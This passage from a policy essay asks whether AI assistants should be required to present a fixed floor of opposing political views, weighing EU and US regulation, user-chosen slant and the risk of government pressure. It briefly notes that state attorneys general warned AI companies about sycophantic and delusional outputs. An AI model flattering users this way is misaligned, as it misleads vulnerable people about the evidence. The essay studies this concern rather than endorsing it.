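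The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer model because it requires very large online platforms and search engines, if they recommend content, to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI and bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but it doesn't require assistants to be balanced.

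US policy currently targets slant introduced by developers more than slant introduced by users. The guidance Hall responded to in the essay discussed earlier comes from a July 2025 executive order that applies only to language models bought by federal agencies. The order requires truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but its exception for partisan answers that users request leaves room for them to set a model's stance. It also concerns judgements that developers encode on purpose, so it might not cover slant that emerges from a user's memory profile.

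A second order, in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI's truthful outputs. A state that required a minimum level of exposure to opposing views could face a challenge on those grounds. The states have been more concerned with sycophancy. That same month, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harm to vulnerable users, not political balance, and warned that sycophantic and delusional outputs might break existing laws.

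### The case for a fixed floor

Showing opposing views by default, but letting users turn them off, fails the people who have most reason to want them later. Someone who turns them off in January and has forgotten doing so by June may mistake six months of agreement for the state of the evidence. Including two sentences on opposing views in every answer would prevent this with little burden, and users could still ignore them.

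Guaranteeing everyone the same minimum exposure to opposing views could also give the public something in common. Suppose an assistant gave both neighbours the same short account of immigration and wages, and its developer published the text. An economist could check it, a union could object to it, and the neighbours could argue about it with each other. That would reduce epistemic fragmentation even if nobody changed their mind. It would partly restore what the teacher in Milano and colleagues' example lost when advertisements became private.

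But these benefits come mostly from publication and reminders, which don't require compulsion. A company can publish a shared account, link to it from partisan answers and ask users every month whether they want to keep their settings. Compulsion would also reach people who have seen the link and refused it, but they are the most likely to distrust a required passage or leave the service.

The argument that a floor protects other people also needs evidence that users harm others by privately setting their assistant's stance. No experiment has followed people who chose a political stance for their assistant, and the Facebook experiment found no measurable polarization from like-minded content. Supporters of a floor can reply that waiting is also risky, because years of one-sided advice might be hard to undo. That risk is a good reason to test floors on volunteers now, measuring what they know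 and whether they stay, but a weaker reason to impose a floor on everyone before the results are in.

### The case against a fixed floor

The main danger of a guarantee is that it gives someone the power to decide what everyone must hear, including which questions are contested, which positions deserve an answer and how strongly to put them. Cook's complaint against the station in Red Lion shows how easily partisans can use such a rule. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that people working for the Democratic Party had encouraged such complaints to pressure hostile right-wing broadcasters. A government could similarly press an AI company to attach the government's preferred reply to every criticism of its immigration policy. A single passage of this kind could reach hundreds of millions of people, risking the homogenization that user choice is supposed to avoid.

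OpenAI's new Spec supports a milder version of this worry. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it allows the model to raise consequences a user has overlooked and help them reflect. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. A guaranteed minimum of opposing views rests on a similar prediction, that the neighbour would be glad to have heard the other side.

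Defenders of a floor can answer that a balanced default requires the developer to make the same choices. A developer that tells its model to describe "significant views" has already decided which views are significant, and most users will never change the default. A floor adds to the developer's power only by preventing users from opting out. Defenders could also propose letting organizations on each side write their own passages, as Cook wanted to answer Hargis in person. This would reduce the developer's influence, though someone would still have to choose the organizations.

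Being unable to turn off a fixed floor matters more when it contains moral arguments than when it contains factual estimates. If the assistant has to report the average wage estimate, a user who thinks it is wrong can point to better studies, and the developer can correct it for everyone. A user who thinks the developer has picked the wrong moral argument for admitting more immigrants has no comparable way to show it. They can only turn the passage off, and a fixed floor would take that option away.
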